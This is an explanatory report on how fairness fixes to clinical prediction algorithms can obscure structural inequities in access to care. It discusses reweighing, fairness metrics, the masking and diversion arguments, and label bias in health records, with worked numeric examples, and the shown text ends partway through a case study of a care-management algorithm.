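# How Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Can Hide Structural Inequity in Health Care

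## Fairness fixes, structural inequity and access to care

A clinical algorithm is a rule that turns recorded facts about a patient into a prediction or a recommendation about care. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for everything from a starting age for breast screening to machine-learning models, which pick up statistical patterns from large sets of past records. Such algorithms often work better for some groups than for others. A model may miss a larger share of the sick people in a poor district than in a rich one. Researchers in algorithmic fairness measure these gaps and try to close them. A fairness fix is a change to an algorithm's data, training, formula or cut-off that is meant to make its results fairer across groups.

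Some disparities in an algorithm's results come from unequal access to care. People who cannot reach or afford a clinic may end up sicker and have sparser medical records. A fairness fix can even out the algorithm's results without easing the shortage of clinics or insurance, and the more even results can then make that shortage harder to notice. The same fix may also bring care to patients the old version overlooked, so this risk does not justify leaving an unfair algorithm alone.

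The stakes are large because many hospitals use these tools. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US acute-care hospitals, summarized by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% reported using AI-assisted predictive models. Those hospitals most often used them to predict how inpatients would fare (92%) and to identify high-risk outpatients (79%).

### From a patient's record to a decision

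In opioid addiction treatment, for example, methadone, buprenorphine and naltrexone reduce deaths among people who keep taking them, but many patients stop early. Reminder calls, help with transport and coaching from former patients can help keep people in treatment, but clinics rarely have the staff to offer these to everyone. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) built models that could help a clinic choose which patients receive this support.

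The inputs were 25 facts that US outpatient programmes record at admission, including age, race, employment, living situation and earlier treatment. The target is the recorded quantity that developers train an algorithm to predict, and one of the two targets here was whether the patient left treatment prematurely. The researchers used 366,825 treatment episodes that ended between 2015 and 2019, with 70% for training the models and the rest for testing them. For a new patient, a model of this kind produces a score, such as a 62% chance of leaving early. Someone also has to set a cut-off. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes the general scheme, in which the algorithm classes a patient as positive when the score exceeds the cut-off. The last step is an action, such as a nurse ringing the patients above the cut-off.

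People make choices at each of these steps, and the choice of target is probably the easiest to miss. Wang and colleagues coded an episode as premature discontinuation if the recorded reason for discharge was dropout for unknown reasons, loss of contact, failure to return from leave or a long absence. They describe these as cases in which people "chose" not to finish, and the quotation marks are theirs. Yet they also list lack of insurance, scarce providers and poor transport among the known reasons why people stop. The same code can therefore cover patients who lost interest and patients who lost their transport to the clinic.

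### Where a fix can act

A developer who finds that such a model treats groups unequally can intervene at several stages. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of fixes published up to November 2022 and sorted them by stage. Some studies used fixes at more than one stage.

Ten of the studies changed the data before training, mostly by drawing a new sample or giving some records more weight. Wang and colleagues tried one such method, reweighing, which gives each record the weight

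w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome).

Suppose Black patients account for 20% of episodes, and 40% of all episodes end early. If race and dropout were unrelated, 8% of the records would belong to Black patients who dropped out. If the actual share is 10%, each of those records gets a weight of 0.8. The weighting removes the association between race and dropout from the training data, as intended, but leaves it unchanged in the clinics.

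A second option is to change what the model predicts, for example by no longer using the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Only three of the 35 studies did this. Nine changed how the model was trained. In the simplest version, developers limit how much error rates can differ between groups, and the training algorithm searches for the model with the fewest errors within that limit.

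Other fixes adjust a trained model's outputs without changing the model. A clinic might flag patients from one group at a score of 50% and patients from another at 40%, or rescale one group's scores to match that group's actual outcomes. Researchers can also change which inputs the model uses. In five studies they added characteristics such as race or sex, and in four they removed them. Removing race does less than one might expect because other inputs often correlate with it. Gao and colleagues cite work in which models inferred patients' race from medical images.

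### Measuring fairness

Every fix aims at some measure of fairness, and the common measures conflict. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives a worked example with two groups of 100 people. The outcome that the algorithm predicts occurs in 20 people in group A and 30 in group B.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom an algorithm flags. If 20 people in group A have the condition and the algorithm flags 16 of them, its sensitivity in that group is 80%. Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, require the algorithm to flag the same share of each group, whatever their health. If it flags 32 of the 100 people in group A, it must also flag 32% of group B. An algorithm is calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed rates. Of 100 people given a 20% risk, about 20 should turn out to have the outcome, and for fairness this should hold within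 each group.

The table follows from Paulus and Kent's numbers when the algorithm makes errors at equal rates in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False alarms among people without the outcome | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 32% | 38% |
| Flagged people who have the outcome | 50% | 63% |

The two groups have the same error rates but different selection rates. Flagged patients in group A have a 50% chance of the outcome, compared with nearly two in three in group B. Shifting the cut-off for group B until its flagged patients also had a 50% chance would raise that group's false-alarm rate to about 39%, almost double the rate in A. Mathematicians have proved that when outcome rates differ between groups, only a perfect predictor can have both equal error rates and equal calibration. Someone therefore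 has to decide which kind of equality matters for the decision at hand. When a flag gives patients something scarce and helpful, such as a nurse's time, that choice determines who doesn't receive it.

Disaggregated evaluation means calculating any of these measures of an algorithm's performance separately for each group, since an average over everyone can hide differences between groups. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* summarizes work by Juhn and colleagues, who found that asthma prediction models had an error rate 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others, which explained part of the gap. Hospitals have begun to run such checks themselves. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin,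 Major and colleagues, 2025) describes how New York City's public hospital system tested two prediction models in its records system for bias. According to Healthcare Dive, 74% of US hospitals with predictive AI checked it for bias in 2024.

None of these measures explains why group B has 30 cases and group A has 20. Gao and colleagues report that specialists call group measures "oblivious" because anyone can compute them from the predictions, outcomes and group labels without knowing what produced those data. Causal measures of fairness are designed to trace a gap to its source, but their use in health is at an early stage.

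### Structural inequity, race and access

Structural inequity is an avoidable, unfair difference that institutions, policies and living conditions produce, and it can persist without anyone intending it. In *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) approach the idea through discrimination law. A rule that appears to treat everyone alike can still disadvantage one group because of unfair social structures that nobody designed to have that effect. Their example is a job advertisement for native English speakers, which excludes fluent applicants from other countries. Similarly, anyone may visit a clinic that opens only on weekday mornings, but people who lose pay for each hour away from work often will not. Researchers use the term social determinant for a condition of a place or institution that shapes health, such as clinic supply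 or school funding.

This report treats race as a social category. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports on the answers 42 organizations and individuals gave to questions about health care algorithms. Themes in their replies included that race is a social construct and that the race variable in medical data lacks a consistent definition. This inconsistency has practical effects. Wang and colleagues' data had nine racial categories, many too small to analyse, so they compared only White and Black patients. They also warn against building a separate model for each race, since that could encourage the false belief that gaps in treatment have biological causes.

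Data on race is still useful for finding unequal treatment. Chakradeo and colleagues note that Danish law prohibits or tightly restricts collecting it. Without this data, a hospital cannot easily check whether its algorithm fails one racial group more than another.

Access to care means whether people can reach, afford and use the health services they need. People whose kidneys have failed depend on dialysis to stay alive, and those treated at a centre usually go three times a week, so they need one within reach. In a research letter summarized by HealthDay (2026), Yu-Chu Shen and Renee Hsia mapped 6,961 US dialysis facilities to find which communities had one within a 30-minute drive. They ranked communities by the Area Deprivation Index, a US ranking of neighbourhoods by socio-economic disadvantage. The index combines 17 indicators of income, employment, education, housing and household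 make-up, according to *Area-based Deprivation Indices and Healthcare-Associated Infections*. Shen and Hsia found no facility within 30 minutes for 2.3% of the most advantaged communities and 11.7% of the most disadvantaged, whose odds of lacking one were more than five times as high. The real difference in access is probably wider, because drive times don't account for patients who have neither a car nor someone to drive them.

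Access to care depends on payment and quality as well as distance. McNulty (2026) reports in *Dialysis Access, Church CKD Screening Address Kidney Care Inequities* that staff at a Miami hospital serving many uninsured people set up routine outpatient dialysis for patients with no one to pay for it. Monthly emergency department visits fell from 29.7 to 4.0, but several markers of anaemia and bone disease did not improve. The care within reach may also be worse. AJMC's *Dialysis Outcomes Tied to Nephrologist Facility Quality, Widening Racial Inequities* reports that 36.0% of Black patients started dialysis at a highly rated facility, compared with 46.2% of White patients, and that the difference remained after researchers adjusted for geography.

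Access to care also determines whom an algorithm scores. Healthcare Dive reported that 56% of rural US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 81% of urban ones. A fairness check on a hospital's patients leaves out people who never reached the hospital, so a model could pass every test above without anyone learning how many of them there are.

### Masking, failure and harm

A fix masks an inequity when it makes the inequity harder to see, or makes it seem solved, while its cause remains. Chakradeo and colleagues make a similar point about a childbirth formula that predicted worse results for Black and Hispanic women, probably because of differences in income, education and insurance. They write that once developers build such differences into an algorithm, the biases become "hidden and legitimized". They are criticizing an unfixed algorithm. The masking argument extends their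 criticism to fixes, on the grounds that a fix can have the same effect.

An addiction programme might adjust its cut-offs until its dropout model is equally sensitive for Black and White patients, so that its annual report shows no gap. If Black patients had been leaving early more often because they lived further from the clinic, they would still live further away. The fix masks this cause only if it leaves someone with a worse view of it or the belief that it has gone. That would happen if the board read "no gap" and dropped its plan for a second site, but not if the board saw dropout rates and travel times on the same page, even with an identical algorithm. Leaving a cause untouched is not enough to count as masking, because almost every repair in medicine would then qualify.

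A fix that hides inequity is different from one that simply fails, because failure is usually visible in the measure the fix was meant to improve. Of the 35 studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed, three reported an ineffective fix and two reported no observable effect. These counts may be too low because the reviewers relied on each study's own definition of success, they suspect that failures went unpublished, and none of the studies had tested its fix in a real clinical setting. Partial success may be more typical. Wang and colleagues found that their fixes narrowed particular gaps but often raised the error rate for another group or made the model less accurate overall.

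Other fairness fixes harm patients directly. Diabetes risk differs between racial and ethnic groups, but a developer might drop race from a risk model to treat patients equally. *Designing equitable algorithms* reports that the race-blind model would advise some Asian, Black and Hispanic patients against screening they could expect to benefit from, and would send some White patients to screening that would do them more harm than good. This harm falls on identifiable patients, and comparing the model's advice with each group's actual risk will reveal it.

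Masking is harder to catch because the fix can succeed by its own measure. It can also help patients. In the imagined addiction programme, a Black patient whom the old cut-off missed now gets a call and perhaps a bus pass, and may stay in treatment because of it. That benefit remains even if the board shelves the second site, but it does not shorten anyone else's journey. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, subtitled "A Policy Change Is Not Enough", studied Black patients on one hospital's kidney transplant waiting list after a formula for kidney function stopped using race. It recorded each patient's insurance, education and neighbourhood deprivation alongside the corrected waiting time. Such information helps keep people from treating a successful fix as an answer to questions about access.

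## The argument that a fair algorithm can hide an unfair system

In the imagined addiction programme, a board read "no gap" in an annual report and dropped its plan for a second site. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued that fairness fixes invite this kind of mistake. Most of them wrote about courts, hiring or lending, so the argument needs some adjusting before it fits a clinic. It has four steps:

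1. A gap in health between groups has structural causes, such as a shortage of nearby clinics.
2. A fairness fix changes the algorithm but not those causes.
3. The fix makes the gap harder to see, or it weakens the pressure to act on it.
4. The fix can therefore leave people worse placed than the algorithm's fairness score suggests.

The conclusion that a fair algorithm can hide an unfair system is not enough to show that hospitals should leave their algorithms alone. Anyone who thinks they should must also show that the fix harms patients more than it helps them.

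The third step contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first, about knowledge, is that the fairness measure hides the gap. The second, about politics, is that the fix uses up attention, money or goodwill that might have gone to the cause. A board could see the travel times and still feel that it had done its share for the year. A misleading report could also hide a gap that nobody was ever going to pay to close. Publishing better figures would help with the knowledge problem but might do nothing about the political one.

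The earlier steps don't always hold either. *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) notes that health inequalities can reflect biology, prejudice, poor access or a combination, and that developers struggle to tell which causes apply to a particular task. If a gap comes from an algorithm's own error, correcting the algorithm may fully remedy it. The second step depends on what the algorithm is for. If it decides who gets a nurse's call and a bus pass, fixing it changes who can reach the clinic. But the fix adds no nurses or buses, so on a fixed budget, helping one patient may mean another gets less help.

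### Injustice without a culprit

The first step of the argument draws mainly on Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher whose work Kasirzadeh (2022) applies to computing in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*. Young says structural injustice exists when social processes keep a large group of people under threat of domination or deprivation while giving others a wide range of opportunities. The people who sustain those processes are mostly following accepted rules and pursuing ordinary aims. For example, a bus company cuts a route with few passengers, an employer docks pay for missed hours, and a clinic signs a lease where rents are low. A patient who lives at the end of the old route then misses appointments and leaves treatment. Each decision can be defended, and the people who made them need not have thought about race.

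Since there may be nobody to blame, Young's idea of responsibility is forward-looking. People whose actions help sustain an unjust process share a duty to work with others to change it, even if they did nothing wrong. A hospital could therefore share a duty to help change the bus route, even though it doesn't run the buses.

Kasirzadeh argues that fairness metrics miss this sort of injustice because they come from theories of distributive justice, which deal with how to share out goods. The good is a loan in Kasirzadeh's example of an applicant called Mandy, and a nurse's call in the addiction programme. A metric can show whether each group gets its share of calls, but not why one group needs more. Kasirzadeh treats distributive and structural justice as complements, so on this view the calls should still be shared out fairly.

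*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) uses health care as a case study and classifies AI bias itself as a structural injustice. On this view, the bias exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities. The same dropout model might be harmless in a district with many clinics but unjust in a district with only one, and testing the model alone could not distinguish the two situations. Naudts (2024) draws on Young's writing about democracy and proposes procedures through which people can voice their needs and experiences, which for patients would probably include transport by bus.

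### What a fairness measure leaves out

Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything outside it, which they call abstraction. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that abstraction fails for fairness because fairness is a property of whole social systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and not of the tools inside them.

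They describe five resulting errors. One, the framing trap, is modelling too little of the system. Their example is a risk score that US courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A developer may guarantee that certain cut-offs keep racial disparity below some limit, but judges follow the score only some of the time. If they depart from it more often for one group, the guarantee may not hold for their decisions. The same could happen with a nurse who has forty flagged patients to ring and time for ten.

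Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, describes this narrowness by distinguishing formal from substantive equality. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. Substantive equality also considers the social hierarchies that shaped people's chances beforehand and the consequences they face afterwards. Green classes the dominant fairness methods as formal and tests them by imagining an algorithm that makes no mistakes.

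Suppose the outcome in Paulus and Kent's example, with 20 cases in group A and 30 in group B, is leaving treatment early. A perfect model would flag exactly those 50 people and pass every test of error rates and calibration. Group B would still have ten more people than group A on course to leave treatment early.

In Green's main example, a flag can lead to jail, so even a perfect model would punish Black defendants for the conditions that had raised their risk. This part of the argument is weaker in much of health care. A flag in the addiction programme leads to a phone call, and Green considers supporting high-risk people instead of punishing them one of the reforms worth making. The argument remains strong where a score restricts care, for example by directing a scarce treatment away from patients with a poor outlook.

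Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, trace the problem to what philosophers call ideal theory. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just world, measures how far the real one falls short and tries to narrow the gap. Researchers who build fairness metrics do this on a small scale, with equality between groups as the ideal. A non-ideal theorist starts from an actual complaint, looks for its cause and asks who is responsible for changing it.

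The choice matters when two gaps look alike but have different causes. In US higher education, East Asian students are well represented compared with White students, and Black students are poorly represented. A metric that requires equal selection rates treats both gaps as the same fault, even though Black students' low numbers stem from a history of discrimination and East Asian students' high numbers arose despite one.

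Ignoring causes can also make a fix backfire. Fazelpour and Lipton describe methods that equalize selection between groups without using group membership as an input. Researchers tried one on admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. Because the method could not use gender, it relied on related information such as an applicant's subfield. It favoured applicants to subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down applicants to male-dominated ones such as machine learning. This equalized selection overall but disadvantaged women applying to the subfields with the fewest women.

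### The claim about knowledge

A fix that reweighs a model's training records could hide a gap between groups. In the earlier example, half of Black patients' treatment episodes ended early, compared with 37.5% for everyone else. Reweighing makes both figures 40%, and a model that learns from the reweighted records will tend to predict about 40% for both groups. A manager who used those predictions to plan services would see no reason to put more services where Black patients live.

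McCradden and colleagues warn that correcting for bias inside a model may produce predictions that rest on relationships absent from the real world, and that people may then mistake fair predictions for fair outcomes. They expect the discrepancy to become evident only in the longer term, too late for a clinician deciding on a patient's care today.

However, anyone with access to the original records can still find the 50% there, so only people who read the predictions instead lose sight of it. Other fixes hide less. Separate cut-offs for each group leave the scores unchanged, and a developer has to measure each group's results before choosing the cut-offs. Making a fix can therefore produce the first figures on a gap, though those figures may not reach the board.

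There is better evidence that researchers rarely measure access. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health care AI published between 2020 and 2024 and recorded how each grouped its patients.

| How studies grouped patients | Studies (of 73) |
|---|---|
| Demographic factors, such as sex, race or age | 66 (90%) |
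| Socio-economic factors, such as income or education | 14 (19%) |
| Clinical factors, such as type of cancer | 10 (14%) |
| Features of the system or institution | 4 (5%) |

Some studies used more than one kind of group. Six of the 73 compared patients by insurance and two by hospital location. None included travel time to care as a variable. A typical study could therefore report equal results by race and sex without measuring access to care. The search covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so it will have missed some work.

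Mahamadou and colleagues also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care and identified eleven groups at risk of unfair treatment, mostly defined by social or clinical circumstances. People involved in the care could name groups that a standard check by race and sex would have missed.

These results support a limited version of the knowledge claim. They show neglect more than concealment, because a gap nobody measured was also invisible before the fix. The fix makes matters worse if readers take "fair by race and sex" to mean "fair". Medical editors have begun to warn against that reading. *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (GMJ News, 2026) reports on an editorial in The Lancet Digital Health that urges hospitals to examine the settings in which they use algorithms as well as the training data.

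### The claim about politics

Powles and Nissenbaum (2018), in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that academics and businesses have rushed to work on AI bias and reduced fairness to something they can measure. In their view, this has also narrowed thinking in ethics, law and the media. The neglected questions include whether anyone should build these systems at all and who gets to decide, according to *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, a summary by the language-services company cApStAn. Powles and Nissenbaum want accountability mechanisms outside the companies, and they want it to always be possible to stop using a system that does serious social harm.

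A fix might also let an institution look fair without changing. Fazelpour and Lipton describe companies that carry on as before, pick a metric and claim a certificate of fairness. They cite the hiring platform Pymetrics, which relied on a single metric when it called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". Selbst and colleagues use "rhetorical closure", a term from the sociology of technology, to describe how the groups involved declare a problem solved and move on. This is easier when they have first redefined the problem as one that a computer can solve. Green goes further, arguing that reforms that change only decision procedures "often obscure and entrench the actual sources of oppression". In Green's view, courts that adopt risk scores make detention look like the proper response to risk and hold back gentler alternatives.

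The Pymetrics slogan shows that a company will advertise a fairness metric, but not that this stopped anyone from pressing for wider change. US employment law offers a somewhat better example. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate for one protected group that is less than 80% of another's counts as strong evidence of unlawful discrimination. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reports that the rule began as a guideline for spotting possible discrimination. Some practitioners now enforce the ratio strictly but sometimes fail to consider other kinds of discrimination and bias. Focusing on a number can therefore lead an organization to neglect other concerns, at least when the law gives that number special weight.

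The political claim also depends on how much the fix reduces the chance of larger reform. Suppose the corrected cut-off keeps six more patients a year in addiction treatment, while a second site would keep 40. If the fix lowers the chance that the board opens the site by five percentage points, the expected loss is two patients a year, and the fix is still worth having. The loss outweighs the gain only if the fix lowers that chance by more than 15 points. That can't happen if the board was unlikely to open the site anyway, so diversion is a serious danger mainly where a larger reform has a realistic chance.

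### Outrage at algorithms

Public anger is one source of pressure for reform, and people may feel less of it when an algorithm is at fault. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies on gender discrimination in hiring. More than 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the United States took part, according to the blog post *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants read about hiring decisions that disadvantaged women and expressed less outrage when an algorithm had made them than when a person had.

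Participants were also less likely to hold the organization responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers argue that this is because people attribute less prejudice to a machine. Participants were more outraged when they learned that the programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

These results bear on the political claim only indirectly. Bigman and colleagues raise weaker collective action against discrimination as a possible implication of their work, but they did not measure it. Another of their results points the other way, since companies gained less in reputation when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. If the public gives little credit for a fairer algorithm, the fix may do little to deflect criticism.

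The explanation is also in dispute. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. That work is a conference poster, but Bigman co-wrote both papers, so a simple rivalry between research teams doesn't explain the conflict. It is also unclear whether either result carries over to clinics. When the cause is a bus route and a lease, there may be no prejudiced motive to be angry about, whether or not an algorithm is involved.

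Bigman and colleagues compared discrimination by machines with discrimination by people, which leaves open how people respond to news that an algorithm has been fixed. To test the political claim directly, researchers could describe the same gap in addiction treatment to hospital board members or voters and tell some of them, chosen at random, that the hospital had corrected its algorithm. Everyone would then say how strongly they supported paying for a second site. Another version could add a sentence saying that patients' journeys were as long as before, to test whether this disclosure restores any lost support.

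Abebe and colleagues mention two episodes in which work on algorithms came before wider action. In one, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that several commercial face-analysis systems performed much worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM responded by reporting more accurate systems. Research and advocacy continued even after these improvements, and several US cities banned police use of face recognition.

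The other episode took place in Los Angeles, where a system called coordinated entry ranks homeless people for a limited supply of housing. The mayor's office drew on it for a homelessness strategy in January 2016, and the city then increased funding for low-income housing and homelessness services.

The two episodes rule out the strongest form of the diversion claim, that technical work on a problem always displaces political work on it. But neither involved a fairness fix in health care, and the order of events doesn't establish what caused what.

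### Using algorithms to find the cause

Abebe and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They agree that equalizing college offers might become a less ambitious substitute for improving high schools in poor neighbourhoods, and that a fairer hiring algorithm might mask a hostile workplace. They reply that computing can also help people notice such problems and argue about them.

Computing can also help diagnose a problem without offering a fix. In one study, researchers used search data to find unmet needs for health information across Africa. Where authoritative websites are scarce, a person searching for help with HIV may get pages about natural cures. The study revealed a shortage of good information that adjusting the search engine alone would not end. Abebe and colleagues think this kind of work is less likely to become a substitute for broader change because it isn't presented as a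 solution. Despite their criticism, Fazelpour and Lipton also consider many fairness metrics useful for spotting disparities that deserve investigation.

Building a model can also be revealing, because someone has to write down what it predicts, and people can then object to that definition. Some pretrial risk scores predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Abebe and colleagues note that many people miss court because they lack transport or are confused about the time and place, which is very different from fleeing. Patients could similarly object to a record that codes them as having dropped out of treatment when they had lost their bus route.

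Even the mathematical conflict between fairness measures can be an argument for wider reform. Fazelpour and Lipton observe that a decision-maker controls only the predictions, while many other people and institutions shaped the data. If no predictions can equalize every measure across groups, some of the repair has to happen elsewhere. Green also reads the conflict as a reason to reduce both the differences between groups before a decision and the harm that follows from it. A hospital that runs into this conflict has learned about differences between groups in its district, as well as about the limits of its software.

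Diagnosing a problem does not ensure that anyone will fix it. Abebe and colleagues point to mass incarceration and homelessness, where the extent of the problem is well known but the will to address it is still lacking. Better figures on access to care could also fail to prompt action.

### The case for partial repair

A hospital that runs a biased algorithm is itself contributing to inequality, so it has a reason to fix the algorithm even if it can't fix the wider system. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, make a similar point about European Union law. The law strictly limits positive action, meaning measures that make up for past disadvantage, and courts have been especially wary of quotas. If every fairness fix counted as positive action, institutions would face a heavy legal burden before correcting anything. Weerts and colleagues argue that many fixes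 aren't positive action because they only stop the institution from discriminating.

Their example is the dating app Breeze, whose developers asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as other users. The Institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to take measures. Breeze didn't have to show that the change would end prejudice in dating. It would be odd to ask for more proof from a hospital that wanted to stop overlooking sick patients.

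Young's forward-looking responsibility adds to this duty. The hospital should correct its cut-offs because the error is its own, and it should join the effort over the bus route because it is part of the system that makes the route matter. Correcting an algorithm also helps identifiable people sooner. A Black patient whose waiting time for a kidney is corrected may move up the transplant list now, whereas a campaign for better insurance could take years and fail.

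Partial repair is harder to defend when the system does harm by working well. Powles and Nissenbaum argue that even apparent success against bias can have perverse consequences. Their example is a face-recognition system that performs poorly on women of colour. If the police use it for surveillance, making it more accurate exposes those women to more surveillance. A rough test for a health algorithm is to ask whether patients would want it to work perfectly on them. They probably would if it offered nurse calls, but might not if it identified people whose treatment an insurer could stop paying for. In that case, it may be better to switch the algorithm off.

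The masking argument can itself become an excuse for not using algorithms that pass the test. A hospital manager who hears that a fix "will not end disparities" may decide it is not worth paying for. Abebe and colleagues warn of a similar effect when experts stress the limits of technology: policymakers may abandon tools that are still useful. Green, one of the sharpest critics of formal fairness, calls it unrealistic to expect any single reform to solve the whole problem. The second site would not solve it either, since some patients would still lack insurance and others would still lose pay for every hour they spent there, but the board should open it anyway.

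## Health records that mistake low access for low need

In the addiction programme's data, one dropout code can cover both a patient who lost interest and one who could no longer get there by bus. Much medical data has the same weakness. A medical record mainly lists the care someone received, but developers often treat it as a list of that person's illnesses. Someone who is ill but seldom sees a doctor looks healthy in such data, and an algorithm that learns from it will tend to give similar people low scores.

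Computer scientists call this problem label bias, because they call the target a label. It occurs when the gap between the recorded target and what it is meant to measure differs between groups. If doctors miss a tenth of diabetes cases in one group and half in another, an algorithm trained on diagnoses pushes the second group behind the first in the queue for help. A target can also be wrong without label bias. If doctors miss a quarter of cases in every group, the algorithm understates everyone's risk but doesn't push one group behind another.

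### From illness to prediction

A man with type 2 diabetes has high blood sugar whether or not anyone has measured it. For his illness to appear in the data, he has to get to a clinic, where a doctor has to order a blood test and make the diagnosis. The clinic and his insurer then record a diagnosis code, a prescription and some payments. A developer trains an algorithm to predict that code, or those payments, for other patients. Ill people can be left out of the data at any step before the algorithm is trained.

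Suppose 200 people in a district have diabetes. Over a year, 125 of them see a doctor, and 100 of those are diagnosed. Of the 100 people missing from the records, 75 never reached a clinic and 25 reached one but left without a diagnosis. A nearer clinic might help the 75, and more thorough testing would help the 25. A developer who sees only the 100 recorded cases cannot tell whether anyone is missing, let alone for which reason.

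Spending is a less reliable target than diagnosis because it keeps adding up after the diagnosis. A patient who has the right diagnosis code but can't get to follow-up appointments still costs less than one who attends them all. In a 2020 essay, Kusner and Loftus observe that treatment people cannot reach is "by definition, cheaper". Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the essay in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader.

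### Two groups with the same amount of illness

A fairness check can miss this problem. In a simple example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who are ill. Doctors have diagnosed 180 of the ill people in group A and 100 in group B. A model flags 80% of the diagnosed people in each group and none of the undiagnosed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 200 |
| Ill people with a diagnosis | 180 | 100 |
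| Ill people the model flags | 144 | 80 |
| Sensitivity measured on records | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity measured on illness | 72% | 40% |

The model identifies 144 of the 180 recorded cases in one group and 80 of the 100 in the other, so an evaluator who has only the records reports 80% sensitivity in both. But 200 people in each group are actually ill, which makes the sensitivities 72% and 40%. Disaggregated evaluation doesn't reveal this gap, since the evaluator has already assessed each group separately.

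The assumption that the model flags no undiagnosed people is too pessimistic, because it can flag some who resemble diagnosed patients in age, weight or other recorded facts. If it flags 20% of all undiagnosed ill people, it finds 4 more in group A and 20 more in group B. Sensitivity measured on illness then rises to 74% in group A and 50% in group B, and the gap shrinks from 32 percentage points to 24.

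The general rule is

sensitivity on illness = d × s + (1 − d) × u,

where d is the share of ill people with a diagnosis, s is the share of diagnosed people the model flags, and u is the share of undiagnosed ill people it flags. If s and u are the same in both groups, the gap between the groups equals the difference in d multiplied by (s − u). It closes only if doctors diagnose both groups equally well or if the model finds undiagnosed people as easily as diagnosed ones. Better clinics could bring about equal diagnosis. Finding undiagnosed people that easily is a tall order for a model that learned what illness looks like from the people doctors had diagnosed.

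Standard fairness fixes work poorly in this example. Lowering the cut-off for group B until the model flags every diagnosed person there would still reach only 100 of the 200 ill people, unless the lower cut-off also caught some of the undiagnosed. Equalizing false-alarm rates is worse, because the records count undiagnosed people as healthy and so treat each one the model correctly flags as a false alarm. If the model flags nobody who is truly healthy, its recorded false-alarm rate is 0.5% in group A (4 of 820) and 2.2% in group B (20 of 900). A developer could equalize those rates by making the model stop flagging 16 of the 20 undiagnosed people it had found in group B. This would improve the model's fairness score but lower its sensitivity to illness in group B from 50% to 42%.

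Reweighing the training records, the method that Wang and colleagues tried on addiction data, would help somewhat in this case. The records show illness in 18% of group A and 10% of group B. Reweighing makes both figures 14%, which brings group B closer to its true rate of 20%. But it helps only because the two groups are equally ill, which nobody could learn from the records. In a district where group B was healthier, reweighing would distort the estimate of its risk.

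### The care-management algorithm

The best-known case of label bias comes from high-risk care management programmes, in which US hospitals and insurers give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, the organizations use algorithms to decide which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools.

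Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but these researchers had its inputs, its target, its scores and data on the patients' later health. They worked with a large academic hospital and compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all of them insured, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

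The algorithm predicted its target, cost, well. At the median score, care later cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was therefore close to calibrated on cost within each group, and an evaluator who checked only cost could have called it fair.

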